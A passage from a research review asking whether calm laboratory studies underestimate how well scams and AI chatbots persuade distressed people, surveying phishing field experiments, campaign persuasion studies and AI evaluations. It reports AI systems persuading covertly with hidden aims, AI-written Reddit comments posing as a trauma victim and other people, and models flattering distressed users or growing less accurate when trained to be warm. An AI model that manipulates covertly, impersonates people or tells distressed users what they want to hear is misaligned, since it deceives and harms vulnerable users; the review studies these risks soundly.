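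Research on false news suggests the opposite. In *Reliance on Emotion Promotes Belief in Fake News* (2020), Martel, Pennycook and Rand ran four experiments with 3,884 people in total. They encouraged some participants to rely on emotion when judging headlines and others to rely on reason. Those relying on emotion believed false headlines more, but not true ones. This is closer to a test of deception than the advertisement experiment, because the results for true headlines show that emotion did not just make people more likely to believe everything.

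It also found a change in belief, where Kircanski and colleagues found none. The two results are compatible because the experiments varied different things. The instruction changed how people judged the headlines but not necessarily how they felt, since people can go with their gut while calm or try to reason while frightened. In a separate survey of 409 people, those who reported stronger emotions at the start also believed more false headlines, but the correlation doesn't show which came first or whether some third trait explains both.

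### Frightening messages

A much larger body of research varies how frightening the message is. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) is a meta-analysis of messages that warn of a danger and recommend a response, covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. Messages that depicted more fear had an effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour that was 0.29 standard deviations larger on average. At that size, the average person who received the frightening message would score above about 61% of the comparison group.

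The meta-analysis found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. This is a reason to doubt that appeals to fear made people change their minds less in the DeepMind policy conversations, although a conversation about farm subsidies differs from the health warnings typical of this research. Fear appeals worked better when the message assured people that they could do what it recommended, and when it asked for a single act rather than a lasting change of habit. Both conditions apply to a fraudulent message telling someone to move their savings tonight.

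These experiments compare messages, though, and a message can be more persuasive because it gives better reasons. Telling people that a disease is severe and that they are likely to catch it both frightens and informs them. An average effect of 0.29 therefore combines the influence of fear and information, and it does not measure whether someone who was already afraid would have responded more strongly.

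Norris and Brookes's account of online fraud centres on how a person's current emotional state interacts with the emotional appeal of a message. An experiment could test this interaction by frightening half the participants about their bank, then giving half of each group an alarming message and the other half a plain one with the same facts. If fear increased susceptibility to the alarming message more than to the plain one, calm participants would be a poor guide to how dangerous alarming messages are. If frightened participants were equally susceptible to both, the emotional wording would matter less than reaching people when they were already frightened.

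## Fraud research in the laboratory and in the field

Fraudsters send alarming messages to people in every emotional state and profit when some of them comply. Researchers can't reproduce the harm, but they can imitate the messages and record who responds. They have done this most often with phishing, in which an email impersonates a trusted sender to obtain a password, money or a click on a harmful link. This lets them compare laboratory results with what people do at home, which studies of AI persuasion rarely do.

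### Test scores and home computers

One such comparison, *Replication* (Canfield, Davis and colleagues, 2017), found no connection between people's scores on a phishing test and whether malicious software, files or web addresses turned up on their own computers. The participants belonged to the Security Behavior Observatory, a long-running study whose volunteers let researchers monitor their home computers. In the test, they played an office worker and judged whether each of her emails was phishing. Their scores did correlate with their answers to a questionnaire about security habits.

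*Better Beware* (Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis, 2019) reanalysed the same people's answers, and its figures suggest that the test had little chance of succeeding. Of 93 people, 84 had at least one malicious file. With only nine clean computers to pick out, even an excellent test might have failed. Malicious files also reach computers by routes other than email, and people who had installed more software were more likely to have them.

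The reanalysis did find one link, which involved resolution, or how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. People with better resolution were less likely to have malicious files (r = −0.27). This could be a fluke, because the researchers tried several measures and this one did not predict malicious web addresses. Resolution was generally poor. When participants were 90–99% sure of their answer about a phishing email, they were right only 56% of the time.

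### Ranking emails and ranking people

Hakim, Ebner and colleagues (2020), in *The Phishing Email Suspicion Test (PEST)*, did find a connection, but they compared emails rather than people. They used 84 simulated phishing emails from an earlier home experiment by Oliveira, Ebner and colleagues. In that experiment, 158 people received one of the emails a day for 21 days, and a browser plugin that they thought was tracking their internet use recorded whether they clicked on the links. Hakim and colleagues later mixed the same emails with others and showed them to 97 students in a laboratory, who rated each one from "definitely safe" to "definitely suspicious".

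The emails that drew more clicks at home tended to seem less suspicious in the laboratory, but the correlation was weak (−0.22) and only just significant (p = 0.048). The home figures were noisy because each email went to only about 40 people. An email that would fool 5% of the public has a 13% chance of fooling none of 40 recipients. Noise like this weakens the measured correlation, so the true one may be stronger.

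Both results can be right, because a test can predict which messages will fool more people without predicting who will be fooled. Suppose a fake parcel notice fools 10% of people at home and a fake prize fools 2%. In the laboratory, 50% of participants think the parcel notice is safe and 30% think the prize is. The laboratory percentages are far too high, but the order is correct. Now suppose Dana does well on the test and Eli does badly. Dana later opens the parcel notice while running for a train and clicks, but Eli reads it on a quiet afternoon and deletes it. Such accidents average out across thousands of recipients, so the parcel notice still fools more people than the prize, but they don't average out for Dana or Eli, who may each see the email only once.

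For AI persuasion, this is a reason to trust a laboratory comparison of two models or two tactics more than a laboratory score meant to identify vulnerable users. But most of the people at home were probably not distraught, and strong emotion could still change which model or tactic ranks higher.

Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues (2024) later tested the same people in both settings. For *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, they sent 182 adults aged 18 to 90 two fake phishing emails a day for 30 days, then had them judge 40 emails in a shorter version of the laboratory test. People who were worse at telling phishing from genuine emails in the laboratory test tended to have been more susceptible at home (r = −0.21, p = 0.006), but the correlation was weak. If scores are normally distributed, someone in the worse half on the laboratory test has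 about a 57% chance of being in the more susceptible half at home, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

The McKnight Brain Institute's *Older age shown as major risk factor in falling for phishing scams* nevertheless called the test a "strong indicator" of who is most susceptible. Age may also explain part of the correlation, since older participants did worse in both settings. But the home measure was crude and may have hidden a stronger correlation. It gave one point each for ever opening an email, ever clicking on a link and ever submitting information, so someone who clicked once scored the same as someone who clicked thirty times.

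### Suspicion and attention

Laboratory tests of phishing often tell participants to look for it. Reithmaier, Thiel and colleagues (2025), in *Vision*, argue that this makes people more alert than they would be at home, where they also have distractions and other tasks. Phishing is also much more common in the tests. It made up half of Kelly Harmon's emails, whereas Canfield and colleagues put the real share below 1%. Knowing a study's purpose may also change who looks vulnerable. PsyPost's *Younger, more extroverted, and more agreeable individuals are more vulnerable* reports one team's suggestion that impulsive people can compensate for poor self-control when they know what a study is about.

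An alert person isn't necessarily better at spotting a scam, and researchers use signal detection theory to separate the two. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues scored their laboratory test with its standard measure:

d′ = z(share of phishing emails called suspicious) − z(share of genuine emails called suspicious)

Here, z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Someone who suspects 80% of phishing emails and 20% of genuine ones has a d′ of about 1.7, and so does someone who suspects 90% and 34%. The second person is more cautious but no better at telling phishing from genuine emails.

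Alberts, Espiritu and Castel (2026), in *Spot the Scam*, gave some of their 214 participants a short training exercise on the common signs of a scam. These people then labelled more emails as scams but did not become better at distinguishing scams from genuine emails. Fear could likewise make people more suspicious, or more trusting, without changing how well they tell the two apart.

It is less clear how much an announcement matters outside the laboratory. In the experiment reported in *Phishing risks in a university student community* (2020), researchers sent fake scam emails to 138 Australian students over several months in 2017. They told only some of the students to watch for scams, and this made no significant difference to how many fell for the emails. However, the sample was small, and people may forget a warning over several months but not during a ten-minute laboratory test.

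Heightened suspicion would make laboratory studies underestimate deception, but ensuring that participants pay attention to the messages has the opposite effect. Participants in the Kelly Harmon tests failed to recognise about 42% of the phishing emails. In the home experiment by Oliveira, Ebner and colleagues, 40 of the 84 emails drew no clicks. Many recipients presumably never read them. The two figures also measure different things, since a person can believe an email is genuine and still ignore it. Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis (2016), in *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*, found that people perform differently when they judge a message and when they decide what to do about it.

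Being in a laboratory can also make people trust what they see there. Gavett, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Phishing suspiciousness in older and younger adults*, invited 193 people to a university to browse four websites and say which designs they preferred. Two of the sites were copies with addresses that didn't match the real companies'. Nobody mentioned phishing, and all but 12 participants tried to log in to the copies. Afterwards, 68 people said something about the websites had seemed suspicious, so at least 56 of them had tried to log in to a copy anyway.

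A third of the participants, and nearly half of the older ones, said that they would have behaved differently at home. They may be wrong, as calm people often are about their own behaviour, but they plausibly relied on the university to keep them safe. Volunteers in an AI persuasion experiment may likewise give a chatbot the benefit of the doubt because researchers provided it.

### A fake government agency

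Researchers can avoid both problems by deceiving people who don't know a test is under way. Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, did this to 644 members of a long-term study of ageing in and around Chicago, whose average age was 86. In late 2021, the participants received letters, and in some cases emails, from the "US Retirement Protection Task Force", an agency the researchers had invented. Its staff also tried to phone each person twice. They warned of unusual activity on a file linked to the person's Social Security and Medicare benefits and asked for personal details to check it.

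The researchers grouped participants by their phone contact with the agency. Most (68.5%) neither answered nor called. Another 15.1% engaged warily, for example by asking what the agency was or refusing to give information. The remaining 16.4% engaged without scepticism, and nearly three-quarters of these gave personal information. Close to 5% of all participants gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

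The figure of 16.4% combines two things that matter separately here, which are whether the agency reached someone and how that person responded:

share deceived = share reached × share deceived among those reached

The agency spoke to 203 of the 644 people (31.5%), and 106 of those 203 (52%) showed no scepticism. In a laboratory, the share spoken to would be close to 100%. Using the 52% as the rate in ordinary life would overestimate it threefold, since the 106 people were only about 16% of the 644. But the 16% understates how gullible people are, because most of the others never had the chance to be fooled.

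Yu and colleagues suspect that their estimate is too low because real fraudsters impersonate agencies that exist. But it could also be too high, because the researchers counted people as deceived for merely confirming that they had not changed their account, which a sensible person might do before hanging up.

The same deception worked much less well by email. Of 223 people who received it, 143 opened it and eight of those (about 6%) clicked on the link, whereas roughly 38% of the people who spoke to the agency gave personal information. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because people who answer calls from strangers differ from people who read emails from them, and some readers may have phoned instead of clicking. Still, a live caller can answer doubts as they arise and leaves no time to think. A chatbot can answer doubts too, though its user can put off replying. Tests with static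 emails may therefore be a poor guide to how effective a conversation can be.

The ageing study found no clear evidence that unhappy people complied more. Its regular measures of depression, loneliness and well-being did not differ significantly between the three groups, and the median number of depressive symptoms was one in every group. People who engaged without scepticism knew less about scams than the other two groups, and less about money than the wary group.

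This is evidence against the idea that lonely or depressed people are much easier to deceive. It has little bearing on acute emotion, because Yu and colleagues did not ask how people felt when the phone rang or whether the news about their benefits frightened them. The two groups that engaged had about a hundred people each, so the study could also have missed a modest difference.

Ethics limit how far experiments like this one can go. The ethics board approved the deception without separate consent, on the understanding that the researchers would meet participants afterwards to explain everything. The pandemic disrupted those meetings, and they were still under way when the paper appeared, almost two years after the calls. Some participants may have spent that time worrying about their benefits. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues told their participants the truth at the end of the study and offered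 to delete their data, and nobody accepted. But their fake emails were fairly harmless. Frightening people on purpose and then trying to deceive them would be much harder to justify.

### Mood and anxiety before the message

The home experiment by Oliveira, Ebner and colleagues came closer to measuring people's emotional state, because participants reported their mood every day. TED's *Why we fall for phishing emails and how we can protect ourselves* explains that these reports allowed the researchers to measure positive affect, or how intensely someone feels pleasant emotions. Nearly half of the participants fell for at least one email. Some emails offered benefits like a discount on an electricity bill, while others threatened a parking fine. Some were more upsetting. A sample in the team's poster, *Age Related Vulnerabilities to Social Engineering Attacks*, told the recipient that someone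 in custody had named them as an emergency contact and that they had two days to respond.

Hakim and colleagues list less positive affect among the traits and states that earlier research had linked to phishing. This does not clearly support the hypothesis that calm studies underestimate manipulation, because low positive affect can mean feeling flat or tired as easily as feeling distressed. Other findings on mood count against the hypothesis. A research overview published by WLRN (2024) reports that a negative mood can make people better at detecting lies, and that a positive mood can make very old people worse at detecting fake news. These findings concern ordinary moods and do not suggest that panic would make someone better at detecting lies.

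Stalans, Chan-Tin and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Phishing Victimization*, surveyed 236 students about their anxiety in daily life and how they make decisions. Three or four weeks later, the university's system for phishing exercises sent each student an email warning that their account would be blocked unless they acted right away. About half (50.8%) clicked on the link, and most of those who clicked entered their student ID.

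Students who were generally anxious and also tended not to put off decisions were four times as likely to fall for the email. This is probably a ratio of odds, so if half of the other students had clicked, 80% of this group would have, which is still a large difference. The researchers measured anxiety before the email arrived, so being deceived can't have caused the anxiety. The result also fits two other studies. In a role-playing study cited by Stalans and colleagues, people who were more anxious about COVID-19 said they were more likely to click on phishing links, and the study that PsyPost covered found that emotionally stable people were less vulnerable.

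Stalans and colleagues argue that whether people put off decisions matters because anxiety can push them in either direction. Some deal with a threat at once to get rid of the feeling, while others avoid the subject. A delay also gives the feeling time to fade. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, people who tended not to put off decisions were over four times as likely to click on a link in an email appeal for a fake cancer fund. That email contained no threat, so delay may also protect people from appeals that don't rely on fear. Alternatively, people who delay may leave more of their email unanswered, including genuine messages.

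The study measured general anxiety, which is a lasting trait, so an anxious student might have been calm when reading the email. Every student also received the same threatening message. Without a neutral email for comparison, we can't tell whether anxiety made students more susceptible to the threat or just more likely to click on anything from the university.

The click rate is also hard to apply to real phishing, because the university's IT department had arranged for the email to pass the spam filter.

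### Emotion in real frauds

People who study actual frauds give emotion a much larger role than these experiments do. AARP, an American organisation for older people, has interviewed convicted con artists who describe getting a target "under the ether", a state of fear or excitement in which the person stops asking whether the offer makes sense. Callers learn to ask about family, health and money, then return to whatever produced the strongest reaction. The state they describe closely resembles the narrowing of attention in Loewenstein's theory of visceral influence.

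Researchers have also analysed recordings of fraudulent sales calls and found that callers often try to create excitement, fear and time pressure. In the terms used for AI systems, the recordings are good evidence of manipulative propensity, but they don't measure persuasive efficacy. In many of them, the person on the other end is an investigator who is pretending to be interested and isn't in the heightened emotional state that the caller is trying to create, so the recordings don't show how a real target would be affected.

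People who live on commission keep using emotional tactics, which is some evidence that they work, since a tactic that never worked would probably die out. But a con artist sees only whether the whole script makes money, and could easily credit the emotional part for sales that came from a plausible story or a long list of phone numbers. It is also easy to forget the targets who became too upset and hung up.

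AARP and the FINRA Foundation have both supported surveys in which fraud victims reported more stressful life events, such as illness, bereavement or money trouble, than other people did. Distress could explain this difference by making people easier to deceive, but there are at least three other possible explanations.

Memory can bias these figures in either direction. People who lost their savings have more reason than people who lost nothing to look back for an explanation, and may find one in a divorce that year. But in Nordgren's experiments, people played down the influence of a feeling once it had passed. Some victims are missing from the figures because they are ashamed or don't know they were defrauded. Yu and colleagues mention a review of 12 interview-based studies of fraud against older adults, all of which had a moderate to high risk of bias.

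Their own results show that such reports may reveal little. Only 6.7% of the people who trusted the fake agency reported being victims of fraud before, compared with 12.6% of those who were wary of it. The difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it might mean that experience makes people careful, or that the people who are easiest to deceive are the least likely to notice.

A survey taken after a fraud may also record stress that the fraud caused rather than stress that came before it. Losing a pension, for example, can lead to debt, illness and divorce, and a respondent could list all of these as stressful events from around that time.

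The third problem is the comparison group. Suppose that fraudsters reach 45% of recently bereaved people, who are at home more and answer the phone more often, and 30% of everyone else. They deceive half of the people they reach in both groups, so 22.5% of the bereaved and 15% of the others are defrauded. A survey would find that bereaved people were 50% more likely to be defrauded, even though grief made nobody easier to persuade. To find out whether grief makes people easier to persuade, researchers need to compare victims with people who heard the same pitch and refused.

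Yu and colleagues could make that comparison because they knew whom their agency had reached, and they found no difference in loneliness or depression. However, their call was a single conversation about a file. In romance scams, including those now run with AI, criminals spend weeks or months creating the emotion they exploit, and no fake email or phone call resembles that.

### Separating emotion from the other differences

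The table shows what participants in the main experiments knew and what the researchers recorded about their feelings.

| Study | Did participants know about the deception? | Record of participants' feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Canfield and colleagues | Yes, they were looking for phishing | None |
| Gavett and colleagues | No, but they knew they were in a study | None |
| Hakim and colleagues | Yes in the laboratory, no at home | Daily mood at home |
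| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | Yes in the laboratory, no at home | None |
| Yu and colleagues | No | Depression, loneliness and well-being, from regular check-ups |
| Stalans and colleagues | No | General anxiety, weeks earlier |

These studies show that laboratory tests give the wrong percentages, rank messages in roughly the right order, and identify the people most at risk only slightly better than chance. But none of the experiments randomly assigned people to be calm or upset before the deception, as Kircanski and colleagues did with their rigged game. Attention, suspicion and stakes also differ between the laboratory and home, so the studies can't show how much of the difference in results is due to emotion.

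An invented example shows how these factors can hide one another. In a laboratory, 40% of calm participants believe a fake email from their bank and say they would click on the link. At home, only 6% of recipients click, but only 10% open the email, so 60% of those who read it click. The laboratory overestimated how many recipients would click, but underestimated how persuasive the email was to those who read it. The extra 20 points might come from fear about the account, but they might equally come from a lack of suspicion, or from the bank's customers being the most likely to open the email.

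Yu and colleagues and Stalans and colleagues dealt with the problem of attention by recording who opened the message. Stakes are harder to equalise, because a real account matters more to its owner than Kelly Harmon's does to a participant. To account for emotion, a researcher would at least have to ask people how they felt shortly before the message arrived, without making them wonder why.

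## Field experiments in which persuasion is weaker than in the laboratory

Inattention at home limited the response to the fake emails and phone calls, and it is one of several reasons AI persuasion tests may overestimate a chatbot's effect. In a test, nobody argues the other side. Participants may also guess which answer the researchers want, and they usually respond within minutes, before any effect has had time to fade.

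### Campaign contact and votes

The best evidence on how much persuasion shrinks outside the laboratory comes from elections. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, analysed 49 field experiments on American campaigns, nine of them their own. In the last two months before a general election, the campaigns' letters, phone calls, advertisements and doorstep visits had an average effect of about zero on which candidate people chose. The best guess from earlier studies was that contact won over one voter in 800, and the highest plausible estimate was one in 175.

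Inattention can't fully explain why persuasion is weaker in the field. In their doorstep experiments, Kalla and Broockman compared people who opened the door and heard the campaign's pitch with those who opened it and heard an unrelated message. The first group had listened to a canvasser face to face, but the pitch had no measurable effect on their vote.

Kalla and Broockman think the main reason is competition. By the last weeks of a campaign, voters have heard the arguments on both sides and can rely on the party label. The timing of the effects fits this explanation. In Ohio's 2016 Senate race, canvassing around the end of August raised support for the Democratic candidate by about 6 percentage points when researchers measured it immediately. That effect had disappeared near election day, and canvassing closer to the election had no effect even when measured immediately.

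Campaigns did better when voters had no party label to follow. In Philadelphia's Democratic mayoral primary in 2015, the same canvassing organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later. So the finding of weak persuasion does not apply to every setting outside the laboratory. Someone deciding whether to trust an unfamiliar investment firm is more like a primary voter than a general-election voter, because they have no party label to rely on and may never have heard the case against the firm.

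### The cost of starting a conversation

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate reaching people from convincing them, a distinction that also mattered in the study of the fake government agency. Their two survey experiments, with 10,417 people, measured only how well chatbots convince people. Chatbots changed opinions about as much as campaign videos did. Newer models would probably be more persuasive, since Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI was more persuasive than even elite competitive debaters.

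To include the first step, Chen and colleagues estimated what each method would cost:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person / share of people reached who change their minds

An online video advertisement costs about 5 cents per viewer, or $100 per persuaded voter, assuming that it persuades 0.05% of viewers. Getting one person to talk to a chatbot cost between $2.39 and $3.68, depending on the recruitment method. Assuming that 5% of these people change their minds, that is $48 to $74 per person persuaded.

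The chatbot looks cheaper but is hard to use at scale. Chen and colleagues ran an advertisement on Meta offering people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, 73 wrote at least two messages. The researchers concluded that chatbots did not currently pose a substantially greater threat to democracy than existing campaign methods.

That conclusion is more reliable than the dollar figures, which rest on an assumption that favours the chatbot. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would remain in real life. The median answer was 14%, but Chen and colleagues used the lowest, 1%. They did not reduce the chatbot's laboratory effect at all, which they acknowledge may be too generous. At 14%, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot.

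### A chatbot with a hidden aim

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* describes an experiment in which 3,160 registered voters were given a custom-built chatbot for everyday tasks. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, it had moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, the covert arguments would have changed about 1% of votes and the open conversation about 21%.

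The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to persuade. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen it mention basic income, so the researchers added an economic news story and economic topic suggestions to everyone's home screen. By the end, 40% of users still hadn't seen it mention basic income. Ordinary users might have seen fewer mentions, because the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

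Lack of exposure accounts for only part of the tenfold gap. Among people who received the hidden argument because of the experiment, the estimated effect was 0.068, twice as large but still far below 0.36. The estimate was about 0.14 among those who had a conversation with an opening for the argument in the 24 hours before the final survey, which suggests that some of the effect fades quickly. This figure is rough because the researchers could not randomise who had a recent opening. The hidden arguments were also brief, with sentences about basic income totalling 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

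Persuasion can also drive people away. Users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to find it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. Laboratory participants have less reason to leave, although some are free to. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants could stop after two exchanges and still receive their fee, but they averaged seven.

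### Guessing the aim and forgetting the argument

Participants who guess a study's purpose may give the answer they think the researchers want (a demand effect). Ji (2026), in *When Reported Intentions Don't Match Behavior*, warns that this may distort people's reported plans to look up a health risk. Knowing the aim can also make people harder to persuade. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, for example, the disclosure card reduced persuasion.

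Follow-up surveys help to separate real persuasion from politeness, because few people will remember months later which answer once seemed polite. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 people again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 but was still detectable. The researchers argue that an effect this durable is hard to attribute to inattention or a wish to please. That is reasonable for the 1.9 points that remained, but the 11 points that disappeared could include some politeness as well as forgetting.

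Shorter follow-ups have found that more of the effect remains:

| Study | Time since conversation | Share of effect left |
|---|---|---|
| *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion*, separate test about social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Chen and colleagues | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 5–10 months | 14% |

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found no decline in a chatbot's effect on moral judgements over two weeks. The study had only about 50 participants, and the two-week result was barely significant (p = 0.043).

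Even if the effect of persuasion on people's opinions fades, they may not recover money they have already handed over. In another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person. About four and a half months later, the conversation had no detectable effect on a new decision about donating, but participants had already made the first donation. Similarly, a panicked saver who is persuaded to transfer a pension may no longer be persuaded a month later but still have lost the pension.

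### Covert comments on Reddit

A University of Zurich field experiment appeared to find strong persuasion without paid participants. From November 2024 to March 2025, the research team posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People there state an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view.

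The team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of comment, which the researchers assigned to posts at random. Generic comments were based only on the text of the post. Personalised ones were also based on the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a language model guessed from their earlier posts. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. Personalised comments earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17%, and those from the trained model 9%, compared with 3% for human commenters.

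The comparison with humans is the weakest part. The researchers randomised the kind of AI comment, but not whether a post received an AI comment or a human one. People on the forum choose which posts to answer and may write a reply quickly, while the AI system wrote 16 drafts and posted the winner of a contest between them. The team also excluded more than half of the 1,061 posts it had answered because those posts had disappeared from the forum. Giving a delta takes little effort, so some may have been given out of courtesy.

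Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that users were furious when they learned of the experiment, and that the university said the researchers would not publish the results. Therefore, no full paper will settle these questions. Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* describes how the AI accounts posed as people with relevant experiences, including a trauma victim and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Reddit's chief legal officer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal action. The university defended its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

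Even if the true rate was well below 17%, the setting matters because these users, unlike voters at their front doors, had chosen the subject and asked for arguments about it.

### Persuasion when the user starts the conversation

Patients also bring their own questions to a chatbot. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese hospital. They offered some patients a chatbot before their appointment, and 17% of those patients used it. The chatbot usually attached warnings to any mention of medication but recommended diagnostic tests freely. The researchers attribute this difference to developers' fear of legal liability.

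Among everyone offered the chatbot, the share who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and the share who had a test rose by 2.7 points, from 23%. Among those who used it, the estimated fall was 27 points and the estimated rise was 16. A slant in the chatbot's advice therefore changed real medical decisions, even though the patients weren't paid to listen and a doctor had the final say. This was not manipulation, however, and the advice may have been good for some patients. The researchers also didn't measure how frightened anyone was.

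The case from political campaigns therefore applies only partly. A distressed user opens the conversation and pays attention because it concerns their own life, so exposure is mostly not a problem unless the hidden aim has nothing to do with their trouble. To change a widow's politics, a company would have to wait for an opening, as the basic-income chatbot did, but it could try to sell her an annuity whenever she asked about money. In the eight-week experiment, 4.5% of conversations were everyday questions about money and work, and 0.04% were about abortion.

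Counter-arguments still offer some protection. The widow might ask her daughter or her bank about the annuity. But no opposing campaign will seek her out, and if she is ashamed of her finances she may ask nobody. She can also stop using the chatbot if she notices that it is biased, although someone who relies on it for comfort may be slower to stop than a participant who uses it to plan trips.

Demand effects are a reason to lower laboratory estimates for all users, whether calm or upset, because people at home have no researcher to please.

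Decay matters less if the user returns every day. Suppose each evening's conversation moves someone by 1 point, and a tenth of the accumulated effect fades before the next evening. The total would level off at 10 points, so a test of one conversation would underestimate it tenfold. The eight-week experiment showed no sign of such a build-up. Users whose earlier conversations suggested more openings received more than twice as many hidden arguments as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. But they averaged fewer than two such conversations in eight weeks, so the experiment is a poor test of the effect of nightly conversations about a bereavement.

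## Tests of how AI models treat distressed users

A chatbot may respond differently to a distressed user, such as a grieving widow, than to a calm volunteer. It might be more agreeable or more manipulative, or it might be more careful. Tests with calm volunteers could therefore mislead developers even if strong emotion made nobody easier to persuade. Researchers can test for such differences without upsetting anyone by giving a model the same request with and without signs of distress and comparing the replies.

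### Advice on rash decisions

In *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, Shin, Han and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial models on three users who were about to make a rash decision. One was an office worker who wanted to quit to write full time and had about 500 followers, $75 a month in writing income and six months of savings. Another planned to quit their job and take out a loan to expand a three-month-old online shop. The third wanted to study and settle abroad without a job or visa plan.

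Each scenario had three versions with the same facts. In the cold version, the user gave all the facts in one message. In the neutral version, the user spread them over several messages without expressing emotion. The distressed version had as many messages as the neutral one but added burnout, loneliness or desperation. Comparing the neutral and distressed versions separates the effect of emotion from that of a longer conversation. In every version, the user asked whether this was a good choice and, after the model answered, insisted on hearing that it would be fine.

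Each model went through each version six times, which made 324 conversations. Another AI model acted as judge and scored the replies without knowing which version they came from. It rated four signs of endorsement (encouragement, optimism, praise and a supportive tone) and four signs of caution (warnings about risk, warnings about money, pointing out weak evidence and advising care), each from 0 to 4:

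endorsement = (endorsement ratings + 16 − caution ratings) / 32 × 100

The average score was 12.2 in the cold version, 18.6 in the neutral one and 31.5 in the distressed one. Distress raised endorsement by 12.9 points over the neutral version (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 19.7). The difference between the cold and neutral versions was not significant (p = 0.083), though a longer conversation may still have a small effect.

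The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also one of the six models tested, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score everything again. In Sonnet's scores, endorsement rose from 27.9 in the neutral version to 41.8 in the distressed one. Sonnet was tested too, but it comes from a different company, and its scores also showed large increases for both Google models. Favouritism in Gemini's scoring is therefore unlikely to explain the increase.

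The table shows the first judge's scores for each model. The changes come from unrounded figures.

| Model | Neutral | Distressed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 47.6 | +22.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3 | 68.1 | +19.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2 | 27.9 | +14.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0 | 21.2 | +13.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.1 | 17.5 | +10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.1 | 6.9 | −3.1 (not significant) |

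The confidence interval for Opus runs from −8.1 to 1.6, so an increase like the other models' is unlikely. In one reply to a distressed user who wanted to emigrate, Opus declined to reassure them and asked whether they wanted to live in the new country or to escape their current one.

Shin and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the individual model, not on whether it is a company's top or mid-priced one. Their comparison of the two Claude models may also reflect age, since the version numbers suggest Opus 4.8 is newer than Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7, after training on guidance conversations, was sycophantic (told users what they wanted to hear) half as often as Opus 4.6 when users asked about relationships. Similar training might explain why Opus 4.8 held steady.

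On average, replies to distressed users still contained more caution than endorsement, scoring below the balance point of 50. But two human coders scored 72 of the replies about 24 points higher than the AI judge did. If that gap held for all the replies, the average for distressed users would be slightly above 50.

The scoring also mixes warmth with endorsement. A supportive tone alone can add up to 12.5 points, almost as much as the average increase. A model that comforted distressed users but gave them the same warnings as other users could therefore score higher for endorsing their plans.

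The distressed user also gave the model new information. The would-be writer said "I can only breathe when I write", and burnout is a legitimate reason to leave a job, even if it doesn't improve the chance of earning a living from 500 followers. Some of the increase in endorsement could therefore be a sensible response to a stronger case for quitting. Endorsement rose in all three scenarios, but three are too few to show how far the result generalises.

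### Models trained to be warm

Some companies train their chatbots to be warm, especially for companionship. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how this affects accuracy. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, had GPT-4o make them warmer without changing the content, and trained five models on the rewritten replies. They then asked the original and warm versions of each model questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

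The original models had error rates of 4% to 35% across the tasks, and the warm versions had error rates 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The abstract gives the increase as 10 to 30 points, but the average increases for the four kinds of question were between 4.9 and 8.6 points.

When the user's message also expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. In a separate analysis, the gap was 12.1 points when users expressed both an emotion and a false belief, compared with 6.8 points when they expressed neither.

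These figures compare two versions of a model, so they don't show how much sadness affects an ordinary one. If an original model got 20% of questions wrong whatever the user's mood, its warm version would get about 27.4% wrong with a neutral user and 31.9% with a sad one. Sadness would add 4.5 points, but a test with neutral users would already have detected the other 7.4 points of the increase.

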